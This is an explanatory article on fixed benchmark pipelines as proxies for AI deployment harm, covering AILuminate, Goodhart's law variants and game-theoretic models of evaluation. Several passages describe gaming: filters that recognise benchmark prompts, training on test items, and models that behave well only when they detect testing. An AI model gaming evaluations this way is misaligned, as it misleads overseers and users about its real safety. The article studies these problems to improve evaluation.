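# Fixed reference pipelines as proxies for deployment risk in AI evaluation: how faithful they are and how they are gamed

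## What a fixed reference pipeline measures and what it stands in for

In AI evaluation, a fixed reference pipeline is a test procedure that an evaluator sets in advance and applies in the same way to every model. The evaluator gives each model the same questions in the same form, marks the answers by the same rule, and calculates the score from those marks in the same way. Most of these models are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, buyers and governments use the scores to compare models, and they often read a safety score as a sign of how much harm a model would cause in use.

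That harm is the target of the test, and the score is a proxy that evaluators can measure in its place. A pipeline has high fidelity if differences in its results closely track differences in the target, so that a model with half as many failures on the test as another causes about half the harm. Fixing the procedure makes the results consistent but doesn't guarantee fidelity, just as a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos light is consistent but wrong.

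### The five stages

People tend to speak of a benchmark as a list of questions with a score attached. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, treat it instead as a chain of operations, each working on the output of the one before:

$$S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))$$

Here *m* is the model and *S(m)* is its score, and the steps run from the inside of the formula outward. *D* is the dataset of questions or tasks, with correct answers where they exist. *P* is the prompt specification, which turns each item into the text the model receives, including instructions, worked examples and any required answer format. *I* is inference, in which the model produces its response under set conditions, such as the randomness of word choice and the maximum response length. *E* is extraction and scoring, which finds the answer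 in the response and judges it. *A* is aggregation, which combines the judgments into one number.

The grader does the judging in stage *E*, and can be a simple rule, a program, another AI model or a person. Some tests need more than one reply, such as those where a model has to break into a practice computer system. For these tests, stage *I* includes a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and repeated turns.

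Berriche and colleagues split the last four stages into nine settings. One is the string of characters at which the model must stop writing. Another is whether answers that the grader cannot read count as wrong or are left out of the calculation. In the audit, a single such choice could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points, so a score depends on both the model and the pipeline.

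### AILuminate, a working example

AILuminate is MLCommons's safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons is a nonprofit association of companies and academics that develops AI benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first full version, in which all five stages are easy to identify.

The dataset consists of 24,000 English prompts that outside suppliers wrote for it. They cover 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Half are for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 prompts per category in each half. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something dangerous, and others imitate one who tries simple tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. MLCommons calls the practice half public, although it openly publishes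 only a tenth of it and supplies the rest on request. The official half is a hidden test set, which developers cannot study. This guards against contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, which can raise a score without making the model any safer on other prompts.

The pipeline sends each prompt as a single message and ends the exchange after the first reply. It can test a complete chatbot as well as a bare model. MLCommons, for example, tests a "system under test", meaning a complete chatbot with its filters, system prompt and randomness setting. These settings can differ between developers, but each developer's must stay fixed, because MLCommons counts any change as a new system.

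The grader is an ensemble of language models that vote on each reply, and people check a small share of the verdicts. MLCommons tuned it to miss as few violating replies as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms in return. It also keeps the makeup of the ensemble secret. A developer who had the grader could install it as a filter in front of a chatbot and get a perfect score even if the system wasn't perfectly safe.

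MLCommons takes the percentage of a system's replies that violate the standard, divides it by the percentage for a reference model, and converts the ratio into one of five grades. The right-hand column below gives the counts for a hypothetical case in which the reference model violates the standard on 120 of the 12,000 official prompts (1%).

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies if the reference has 120 |
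|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies, whatever the reference does | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 60 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more | 360 or more |

The reference pipeline is the whole evaluation procedure, while the reference model goes through that procedure like any other system and provides the score that others are graded against. MLCommons builds the reference model from the two best scorers among models with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (a rough measure of model size), and it uses the worse of their two scores. The reference score can therefore change even if the pipeline doesn't. For example, a chatbot with 100 violating replies gets a grade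 of Good against a reference of 120. If small open models improve until the reference is 60, the same chatbot gets a Fair for the same replies.

When a system is graded against a reference model, the grader's false alarms inflate both counts, so part of the error cancels in the ratio. Some error remains, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that the error band around a result can span several grades. Because the reference models are small open models, a grade of Good only describes how a system ranks against them. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the public results page, describes good grades as a sign that risk is as low as or lower than the reference within the tested scope, not that the system is free of risk.

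As of June 2026, MLCommons still listed the safety test as version 1.0, though its FAQ had listed a version 1.1, with French added, a year earlier. The test was still single-turn. A separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's safeguards, was at draft version 0.5. By then the whole family of tests had grown to 59,624 prompts and 109 benchmarked models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

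MLCommons's rules for participants reflect many of the problems it expects. Developers may not tune a system to selectively refuse the topics in the hazard list. They may not advertise a grade for a system that differs from the tested one, and they must declare results from retired versions obsolete. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons also asks developers not to train on the practice prompts, and after an official test it gives them only the final grades, not the prompts the system failed on.

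### The target as expected harm

In AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues adopt the OECD's definitions, under which a hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. They state that their list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". Many readers of a safety grade will want to know about that risk, so this section sets out what assessing it would need.

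One simple way is to divide a model's use into contexts and add up the harm expected in each:

$$H(m) = \sum_c p(c) \times f(m,c) \times s(c)$$

*H(m)* is the expected harm per conversation with model *m*. For each context *c*, *p(c)* is how often the context occurs, *f(m,c)* is how often the model fails in it, and *s(c)* is how severe such a failure is on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a hazardous request and the model fails on 2% of these, which gives 2 failures per million conversations. Suppose also that the model fails in 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations, which are nearly all the rest, giving about 10 more failures per million. A test made up solely of hazardous requests then covers 2 of the 12 failures. If the developer halves the failure rate on hazardous requests, the test score halves, but the total only falls from 12 to 11.

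So far every failure has counted the same, but weighting failures by severity can reverse the conclusion. If a failure on a hazardous request does five times as much harm as one on an ordinary request, the two contexts contribute equally to the total harm. If it does a hundred times as much, hazardous requests, which the test covers, account for 200 of 210 units of harm, and halving the failure rate on them reduces the total to 110.

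The ranking of models can flip in the same way. Imagine a second model that fails on only 1% of hazardous requests but in 2 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations. It has 21 failures per million against the first model's 12, yet it scores better on the test. It is the less harmful model only if a failure on a hazardous request is more than ten times as severe as one in an ordinary conversation. Below that ratio, the test ranks the two models in the wrong order. Determining which case holds requires data on frequency and severity that the test doesn't provide.

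AILuminate's overall score is effectively a version of this sum with most of the terms set by convention. The 12 hazard categories have equal weight because each has 1,000 prompts. Every violation has a severity of one, so a defamatory sentence counts as much as help with a nerve agent. Ordinary conversations have a weight of zero. These choices are reasonable for comparing how well chatbots resist bad requests, but they are not estimates of how often such requests occur or how much damage follows.

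Better estimates of frequency would have to come from production traffic, the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released model. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use recorded prompts from real users because of privacy requirements and the nature of the material. An appendix to their paper lists ways a benchmark can fail and possible remedies. The remedies include drawing prompts from deployed systems and publishing a comparison between test prompts and production traffic, both marked as not adopted. MLCommons acknowledges "considerable variance in test outcomes relative to actual behavior" on its page of French results.

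The formula treats *p* and *f* as fixed, but how often a model fails on hazardous requests depends on who makes them and how hard they try. People who want dangerous help look for a model that gives it, and they rephrase after a refusal. In an exploratory study for AILuminate, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated optimisation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate under standard use, but every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts.

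### Why anyone fixes a pipeline

Evaluators don't tailor the test to each model and each use, mainly because nobody could then compare the results. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Developers who reported safety results mostly reported a narrow selection that differed from one developer to the next. If one company publishes its rate of violent content and another its rate of biased answers, a buyer learns little about which product is safer.

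A company that adapts a model to its own business can weaken the model's safeguards without noticing. MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide to the AILuminate benchmark, recommends repeat testing to catch such drift. The results are comparable only if the test procedure stays the same between runs. Comparing AILuminate's grades also requires the same reference model, which is a reason to keep the raw percentages.

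A fixed pipeline also costs less than human grading. People still give the most trustworthy verdicts on whether a reply is harmful, but reading 12,000 replies per system takes a long time, and Ghosh and colleagues add that human judgments are hard to repeat exactly. An automatic grader with fixed settings can mark a hundred systems for little more than the price of the computing. It also lets others check some of the work. MLCommons has compromised between reproducibility and secrecy. Anyone can run AILuminate's demonstration version, which has 1,200 published prompts and an open grader, but the official grade depends on secret prompts and a secret grader, so outsiders cannot check it.

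Fixing the procedure also removes the evaluator's discretion. An evaluator with nine settings to choose and no rule for choosing them can try several combinations and keep the one that looks right, a judgment that may depend on whose model it is. Setting a rule before anyone has seen the results prevents this, but doesn't ensure that the rule is good. Berriche and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a valid evaluation, since a test can produce the same result every time and still fail to measure what it is meant to measure.

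### Who relies on the results

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot misbehaves, but the developers of the most advanced models rely more on tests of what a model can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in November 2024. The developer works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, designs proxy tasks for the dangerous activity, and tries to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding it from release. If it fails, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy.

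That inference holds only if the proxy task is a necessary step, so that a model that cannot do it also cannot do the dangerous thing. Barnett and Thiergart think this assumption may be defensible where the worry is human misuse and the evaluators understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might reach the same end by a route no human would take. The inference also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, computing power or further training. A model can fail a task because the evaluators gave it a poor scaffold and too little time, and its score will look the same as if it lacked the ability.

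Safety cases make these assumptions explicit. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. AI researchers have borrowed the practice from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) draft one for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. They then turn the scenarios into capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice problems in computer security. To show that a model is bad at finding security flaws, the developer shows that it failed a set of these exercises. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues call this step a substitution. It depends on a separate claim that the exercises and test conditions represent the real world, and the developer needs separate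 evidence for that claim.

The law has begun to depend on evaluations too. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks those models may pose, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives providers a way to show that they comply. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, point out that EU law allows the regulator to demand only what is suitable, necessary and balanced, and that there is no established method for deciding how much evaluation that is. A cheap standard test places little burden on providers, but its legal suitability depends on its fidelity, meaning whether it carries real information about the risk.

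Governments also build their own tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale's head of policy stressed that the questions had to be new to the models and the data had to stay held out, because models "overfit" to widely circulated tests.

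### Infidelity and gaming

That remark is about a different problem from the one in the expected-harm example. The test there missed five-sixths of the failures because of infidelity, a mismatch between proxy and target that exists even when nobody is trying to improve the score. AILuminate has plenty of infidelity by design. A chatbot that gives a sound first reply but starts encouraging self-harm after forty messages can still get a good grade, because the test stops after one message. Medical advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recounts that the makers of AILuminate's predecessor listed such problems while building it, because they worried that the benchmark would give people a false sense of safety.

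Gaming means improving the pipeline's result without a matching improvement in the target, and it requires someone or something to optimise that result. If the developer of the earlier model, which fails on 2% of hazardous requests, makes it more careful with such requests in general, the measured rate drops to 1% and total failures drop from 12 to 11 per million. If the developer instead trains it on the practice prompts, and the official prompts are similar enough, the measured rate may also drop to 1%, which would make the two reports identical. But the model would still fail on 2% of the hazardous requests that real people make, and total failures would stay at 12 per million.

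Gaming is sometimes hard to separate from real improvement. A developer who spends the entire safety budget on the sixth of failures that the test covers has made a real improvement, but has also chosen what to fix based on the test. Gaming also doesn't require bad intentions. When MLCommons tests a commercial chatbot, it sends the hidden prompts to a server run by the vendor or a hosting service, and it warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data by accident. The next model's score would then overstate its safety, even though nobody had cheated. On the same page, MLCommons says it believes there is "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat' the benchmark", which seems slightly at odds with the threat of a permanent ban.

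The model itself may also optimise for the test. Training rewards whatever scores well, so a model may learn to behave well only when it expects to be scored. Evaluators therefore worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether the model states this or researchers infer it from its behaviour. A model that behaves this way can fail at different rates in testing and in use, even when the requests are identical.

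Gaming and poor coverage of real use are separate problems, and a remedy for one does little for the other and can make it worse. Keeping the prompts and grader secret makes gaming harder, but a secret single-turn test covers no more of real use than a published one, and outsiders have a harder time seeing what it omits. Publishing everything would let critics check the prompts against production traffic, but it would also let every developer tune its models to the test.

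## Formal models of what a fixed test rewards

Whether an evaluator should publish a test or keep it secret depends on how developers respond to it. Economists have studied similar responses to sales targets, school exams and crime statistics. Their models, adapted to AI, help explain when a better score goes with less harm.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any measure that stops working once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it.

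Regressional Goodhart arises from random error alone. If a score equals true quality plus a random error, choosing the best score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a chatbot whose true failure rates vary around 2%, and the test's random error has the same bell-shaped spread as the true rates. A version that scores 1% then has an expected true rate of 1.5%, since on average half of its apparent advantage is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart to correct, because someone who knows the size of the error can allow for it with Bayes' rule.

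In extremal Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated over the ordinary range but not beyond it. Among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse more hazardous prompts probably cause less harm. If a developer pushes refusals to the limit, the chatbot never violates the standard, but it also won't tell a parent what to do when a child has swallowed bleach. This failure would be hard to predict from data on ordinary chatbots.

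Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, careful developers might make chatbots that give sounder medical advice and also add more disclaimers. If a test passes any advice with a disclaimer, a less careful developer can raise a chatbot's score by adding one to every answer, without improving the advice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so an automatic grader may learn to favour length, and training against that grader then produces longer answers that are no better.

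Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A developer could similarly earn a good grade from a safety pipeline with a filter that recognises the style of the benchmark's prompts, blocks those, and lets most real hazardous requests through. The second party could also be the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated its models as too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

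*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the "regressional" category doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection has some merit, since noise inflates the top score even if nobody changed a model in response to the test. But evaluators have a practical reason to keep the regressional category, because a developer who tests fifty versions and releases the best scorer gets a score inflated in this way.

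The four mechanisms don't determine how bad the outcome gets. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where optimising the measure too far is merely useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. For a safety test, that tail consists of models that score well and then fail badly in use. Evaluators have seen few such cases, so they know little about whether optimising too far for the test would be useless or harmful.

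### A test that covers half the contexts

A developer can also make real improvements in the wrong contexts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a chatbot in four equally common contexts. In each one, 12/(1 + *e*) replies per thousand are harmful, where *e* is the developer's effort in that context. The developer has 4 units of effort, and the test covers only two of the contexts.

If the developer puts 2 units into each tested context, the rate there falls to 4 per thousand, which is the test result. The untested contexts stay at 12, so the true average is 8. If the developer instead spends 1 unit in each of the four contexts, the test result and the true average are both 6. Concentrating effort on the tested contexts therefore improves the test result but worsens the true average. This happens because effort has diminishing returns. The second unit in a tested context lowers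 its rate from 6 to 4, while the same unit would have lowered an untested context's rate from 12 to 6. Both products are still safer than one with no safety work, which would have a rate of 12.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) contains a general theorem of this type, which shows that if an optimiser pursues a proxy that leaves out some of the attributes people care about, and the process converges, the omitted attributes end up at their minimum. Real developers presumably also care about the harm their products do, because of conscience or liability. Wang and Huang (2026) allow for such mixed motives in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They model an AI system that a designer trains with a reward signal, using mathematics from a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which agents move effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

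Wang and Huang give the optimiser a weight λ on the measured result and 1 − λ on the true goal. They prove that with a fixed budget and incomplete coverage, any λ strictly between 0 and 1 makes the overall outcome worse than the best possible one, and that the unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than they should. Applied to the four contexts, their model gives these results:

| Weight on the test score (λ) | Effort in each tested context | Effort in each untested context | Test rate per thousand | True rate per thousand |
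|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 or more | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

A developer who gives real harm a fifth of the weight ends up with exactly the same product as one who gives it none. At the other end of the range, with λ at 0.1, the loss is less than 0.02 harmful replies per thousand. Wang and Huang call the distortion structural, "not a correctable bug". That is fair given their assumptions, but the distortion can still be trivial, as it is when λ is 0.1.

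They expect it to grow as models get more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension on which something can go wrong, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator who runs ten checks per tool can cover every dimension with 10 tools, but at most a fifth of them with 100. This doesn't show that harm grows at the same pace, because many of the pairs may rarely matter.

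### The evaluation game

The developer in the example neglects two contexts because it knows the test doesn't cover them. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study whether an evaluator could get a better result by revealing less about the test. They model testing as a game between an evaluator, who wants a model that does well at everything society cares about, and a developer, who wants a high published score.

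The game has a finite set *F* of all relevant tasks. Each task *f* has a social relevance µ(*f*), for example the probability that a user brings it to the model. The evaluator's payoff is the model's average performance across *F*, weighted by µ. Neither player has to know all of *F*, and it may include tasks that neither has thought of.

The evaluator first publishes a scoring rule and a procedure for selecting tasks. The developer studies both and chooses a model. If the procedure involves chance, the evaluator then draws the tasks. Finally, the evaluator posts the score, which is the developer's entire payoff.

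When a test is deterministic and published, the developer knows exactly which tasks will count. The developer's payoff depends only on those tasks, so work on any other task adds nothing to it, however much that work would help users. A better scoring rule can't change this, because it can use only the results from the tested tasks.

Truong and colleagues prove that every fixed public test can fail to select the best model. They take a model that misses the top score and suppose it is so good at one additional, untested task that society would prefer it overall. The developer still builds the top scorer. The theorem shows only that for each published test, some possible set of tasks and relevance weights makes the test fail, and it leaves open whether the actual world is like that. If whatever improves performance on the tested tasks also improves it on the untested ones, a fixed public test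 may still select the best model.

Their remedy is randomisation. In the simplest version the evaluator draws one task at random from a private bank and scores the model on it alone. The developer now has to guess. Let π(*f*) be the developer's belief about how likely each task is to come up. Its best response is the model with the highest average performance weighted by π, and society's loss compared with the best possible model has an upper limit:

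$$\text{loss} \le 4B \cdot TV(\mu, \pi)$$

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models on any single task. *TV* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. It is 0 if the developer's beliefs match social relevance exactly and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

In the four-context example, µ is 0.25 for every context. Suppose the developer expects the two familiar contexts with probability 0.3 each and the other two with probability 0.2 each. The distance is 0.1. *B* is 9.6 per thousand, the difference in rate between a context with no effort and one with all 4 units, so the theorem's limit on the loss is 3.84 per thousand. The developer's best response is to spend about 1.2 units in each familiar context and 0.8 in each of the others, which gives a true rate of 6.06 per thousand. The actual loss is 0.06 per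 thousand, less than a sixtieth of the limit.

An advantage of this scheme is that the evaluator can give developers a reason to prepare for tasks it doesn't have, as long as they think those tasks might come up. For the same reason, hiding the individual items isn't enough. AILuminate's hidden prompts make it harder to memorise answers, but MLCommons publishes the list of hazards, so developers have no reason to prepare for a hazard outside it.

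### What repeated testing gives away

A score from a single random task is too noisy to rank models by. Averaging over *k* tasks reduces the variance roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, as long as *k* is small compared with the bank. But every task in a published result tells the developer something about what the evaluator has. After *t* rounds the developer has seen *m* = *kt* tasks, and Truong and colleagues derive a limit on the loss that rises with *m*:

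$$\text{loss} \le \frac{4B\,m}{m + |F|}$$

Here |*F*| is the number of tasks in the whole set. With 1,000 tasks and 20 revealed per round, the developer has seen 200 tasks after 10 rounds, and the limit is 4*B* × 200/1,200, or about 0.67*B*. After 50 rounds, the developer has seen 1,000, and the limit is 2*B*.

A loss of 2*B* is impossible because two models can't differ by more than *B* on any task, or therefore on a weighted average of tasks. The formula is thus uninformative once *m* passes a third of |*F*|, which happens in round 17 of this example. Only the upper limit can approach 4*B* over time, although Truong and colleagues write that the misalignment itself does. Their proof can also be tightened by comparing the two models task by task, which replaces 4*B* with 2*B* in both formulas and keeps the leakage limit informative until *m* reaches |*F*|.

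The formula also depends on the developer changing its beliefs slowly. The proof assumes that the developer's initial beliefs match social relevance and carry as much weight as |*F*| observed tasks. The theorem as stated gives them the weight of only one observation, so 20 revealed tasks would far outweigh them, and the limit would exceed *B* in the first round.

Both versions describe how bad leakage could get, and the actual damage may be far smaller. If the evaluator's bank happens to reflect what matters to society, the developer learns the right priorities and leakage does little damage. Leakage is dangerous when the bank is biased, so Truong and colleagues add an evaluator who keeps finding gaps, for instance through user complaints, and shifts the test towards them. They simulate this with 400 tasks built from a large multiple-choice benchmark, where the evaluator starts with 90 tasks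 covering four of eight underlying skills. Without correction, the loss keeps growing over 200 rounds, and faster if the evaluator reveals more tasks per round. With correction, it peaks and then declines.

Revealing many tasks and correcting slowly produced the worst results, and Truong and colleagues consider this combination the default for many benchmarks. They mention that HELM, Stanford's suite of language-model tests, added only about 20 new benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

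They also offer a formula for the best number of tasks per round. If the set has 1,000 tasks, the evaluator corrects a tenth of its distribution each round, and task scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 3 tasks. The average of 3 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 0.17, and few buyers could use a leaderboard on which scores vary that much from one draw to the next. The formula adds the variance to the loss with equal weight, but an evaluator who needs stable rankings would choose a much larger test.

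### Beliefs, fake gains and hidden weights

The case for randomisation depends on what the developer believes. A developer that expects questions about coding and mathematics, because evaluators have always asked about them, will prepare for those subjects even if the questions are drawn at random. A developer responds as society would wish only if it knows about nearly all relevant tasks and expects the evaluator to test them in proportion to their importance. Truong and colleagues argue that leading developers are well informed about new capabilities. That may be true, but a developer can be well informed about capabilities and still not expect a test on a rare kind of harm to vulnerable users. They concede that it is not always possible to measure these beliefs.

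A second assumption is that developers always make real improvements on whatever the evaluator measures. The game leaves out memorised answers, filters that detect test prompts, and models that behave well only when tested. If the test rate of 4 in the four-context example came from such gaming, the true rate would be 12 instead of 8. Randomising over a large bank of tasks makes memorising specific prompts less rewarding, but it does not address models that can distinguish tests from ordinary use, because every task in the bank is part of a test.

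The game also has one developer, who maximises the expected score, and an evaluator who acts in society's interest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden tests in a simulated market with six developers, investors, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers. The simulation runs for 40 monthly rounds, and language models play some of the organisations. The main outcome is the gap between a model's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark.

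Moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks shrank the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, including Clinical Reasoning. That benchmark mainly tests knowledge, but its hidden version gave more credit to general reasoning, at which the simulated developers were stronger, so scores rose without making customers better off. When Dave and colleagues measured the gap only against customers who care most about safety, the direction of the change reversed on four of the 13 benchmarks.

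The simulation represents secrecy mostly as a shift in the weights that the hidden benchmark gives to different skills, and these results follow partly from that choice. In runs where simple rules replaced the language models, rescoring the same capabilities under the hidden weights accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap. The effect on what developers had built was indistinguishable from zero on 11 benchmarks. The simulation therefore offers little support for the idea that secrecy broadens effort, but it hardly refutes the idea, since the developers had no instructions to work out the hidden weights. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and state that it "predicts no real market".

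### How much each item should count

An evaluator who has chosen the tasks still has to combine the results. Most benchmarks take a plain average, which treats every item as deserving the same investment. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) derive the weights that would give developers the best incentives. Their model, from the same economic tradition as Wang and Huang's, has a designer who publishes a weighted score and a developer who decides how much effort to put into raising it.

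With a single item the reasoning takes a few lines. Let *w* be the value to society of improving the item by one unit, *x* its improvability (how much it responds to effort for a given cost), *s* the variance of the result and *r* the developer's aversion to risk. If the designer gives the item a weight *v*, the developer raises performance by *xv*. Society gains *wxv*, the effort costs ½*xv*², and the risk to the developer costs another ½*rsv*². The total is largest at

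$$v^* = \frac{x\,w}{x + r\,s}$$

A test item should get more weight if it matters more, if developers can improve their performance on it with little effort, and if its result is reliable. Noisy items should get less weight because a developer may not work on something if chance could erase the gain.

In safety tests, the formula can give a severe hazard almost the same weight as a minor one. A severe hazard with *w* = 10 that is hard to improve and hard to measure, with *x* = 1 and *rs* = 9, has an optimal weight of 1. A minor hazard with *w* = 1, *x* = 9 and *rs* = 1 has a weight of 0.9, although it matters only a tenth as much. These weights may be right for steering investment, but they would badly mislead someone who reads the total as an estimate of expected harm, which needs weights proportional to frequency and severity. The two sets of weights generally agree only if noise and risk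 aversion are negligible or happen to affect every item in the same proportion, so one published total usually can't serve both purposes.

Haupt and colleagues also estimated the three ingredients for standard multiple-choice questions. They took social value from a survey of 1,500 workers about where they would welcome AI, improvability from a family of small models with different amounts of training, and noise from eight repeated training runs of an even smaller model. Only 6% of the weighted links between questions and work activities involved activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance. For half of the questions, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) was the cheapest way to improve performance. Questions that responded best to more general pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve, so scoring by a plain average probably draws investment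 towards the cheaper half.

The audit is more useful as a demonstration than as a guide to particular benchmarks. Its models are several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones, and its measure of welfare leaves out consumers and, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge, safety effects on third parties. A version for safety tests would also need to weight each hazard by severity.

### When a result settles a decision

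People usually consult a safety score to make a decision, such as whether to release a model. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose a criterion for when a benchmark result is sufficient for such a decision. They call a benchmark complete for a decision if the same action is correct for all candidates with the same result. A single pair of candidates with identical results but different correct actions shows that the benchmark is incomplete for that decision.

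The four-context example produces such a pair. One developer spends 4 units on the tested contexts and gets a test rate of 4 and a true rate of 8. A richer developer spends 2 units in each of the four contexts, 8 in all, and gets 4 for both rates. A regulator that wants to allow only models with a true rate below 6 should reject the first model and approve the second, but their test results are the same. More careful statistics can't separate them. The regulator needs another measurement or trustworthy knowledge about how the contexts are related.

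Error bars don't solve this either. In an artificial dataset, Mansouri and Arai constructed 95% intervals that contained the measured quantity 94.98% of the time but the quantity that mattered for deployment only 10.07% of the time.

They then applied the idea to JARVIS, a public collection of materials-science data. The benchmark tested predictions of formation energy, an indicator of a compound's stability, while the decision was whether a material's band gap, an electronic property, exceeded a set threshold. In one split of the data, the model with the most accurate formation energies led to 613 wrong decisions. An alternative procedure made no wrong decisions. It measured the band gap unless all the known materials with similar predictions fell on the same side of the threshold.

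Mansouri and Arai call that split representative, yet they write in their methods section that they chose case studies for the largest difference between the models. The averages over 15 models, with 50 splits each, are a better guide. On average, wrong decisions fell from 20.3% to 0.128%. But the procedure decided only about 2.5% of cases from the benchmark and sent the rest to direct measurement, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Formation energy was also an unpromising proxy for band gap, so the size of the failure is weak evidence about proxies chosen with more care.

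The cost calculation is more useful. In JARVIS, direct measurement was worthwhile if it cost less than 20.7% of what a wrong decision cost. In a second dataset, on the toxicity of chemicals, only 1.19% of decisions based on the benchmark alone were wrong, so measurement was worthwhile only if it cost less than 1.18% of what a wrong decision cost. An AI developer could compare the cost of a further safety study with that of a mistaken release in the same way. This would be harder than in materials science, because no laboratory can directly measure the harm that an unreleased model will do to millions of users.

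### The quantity the models leave open

All these models depend on outside estimates, including how much developers care about real harm, what they expect evaluators to test, and how severe each failure is. The most important may be how far safety work in one context carries over to others. The four-context example assumed no carry-over, and working only on the tested contexts led to 2 more harmful replies per thousand than equal effort. If each tested context instead has an untested partner, and half of any effort in one also benefits the other, a developer who works only on the tested contexts still gets a test rate of 4. The true rate is now 5, compared with 4.8 under equal effort. The difference falls from 2 to 0.2, and with full carry-over it would disappear.

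Theory is compatible with any of these values. Choosing between them requires measuring what happens to untested behaviour when a developer trains a real model to do better on a test.

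## Experiments that keep the model and change the test

To measure how far safety work carries over to untested behaviour, researchers have to retrain a model and check it in many contexts. It takes fewer resources to put the same questions to the same model, change part of the test procedure and compare the scores. Any difference that isn't due to chance must come from the procedure.

It hardly matters which test procedure an evaluator fixes if changing the procedure barely changes a model's score, but if the score changes a lot, the published score depends on the model and on choices that another evaluator could have made differently.

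### Six models in four set-ups

Developers usually run safety benchmarks on a bare model, but many of their customers put a scaffold around it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether adding a scaffold changes the scores of six models, using their February 2026 versions: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

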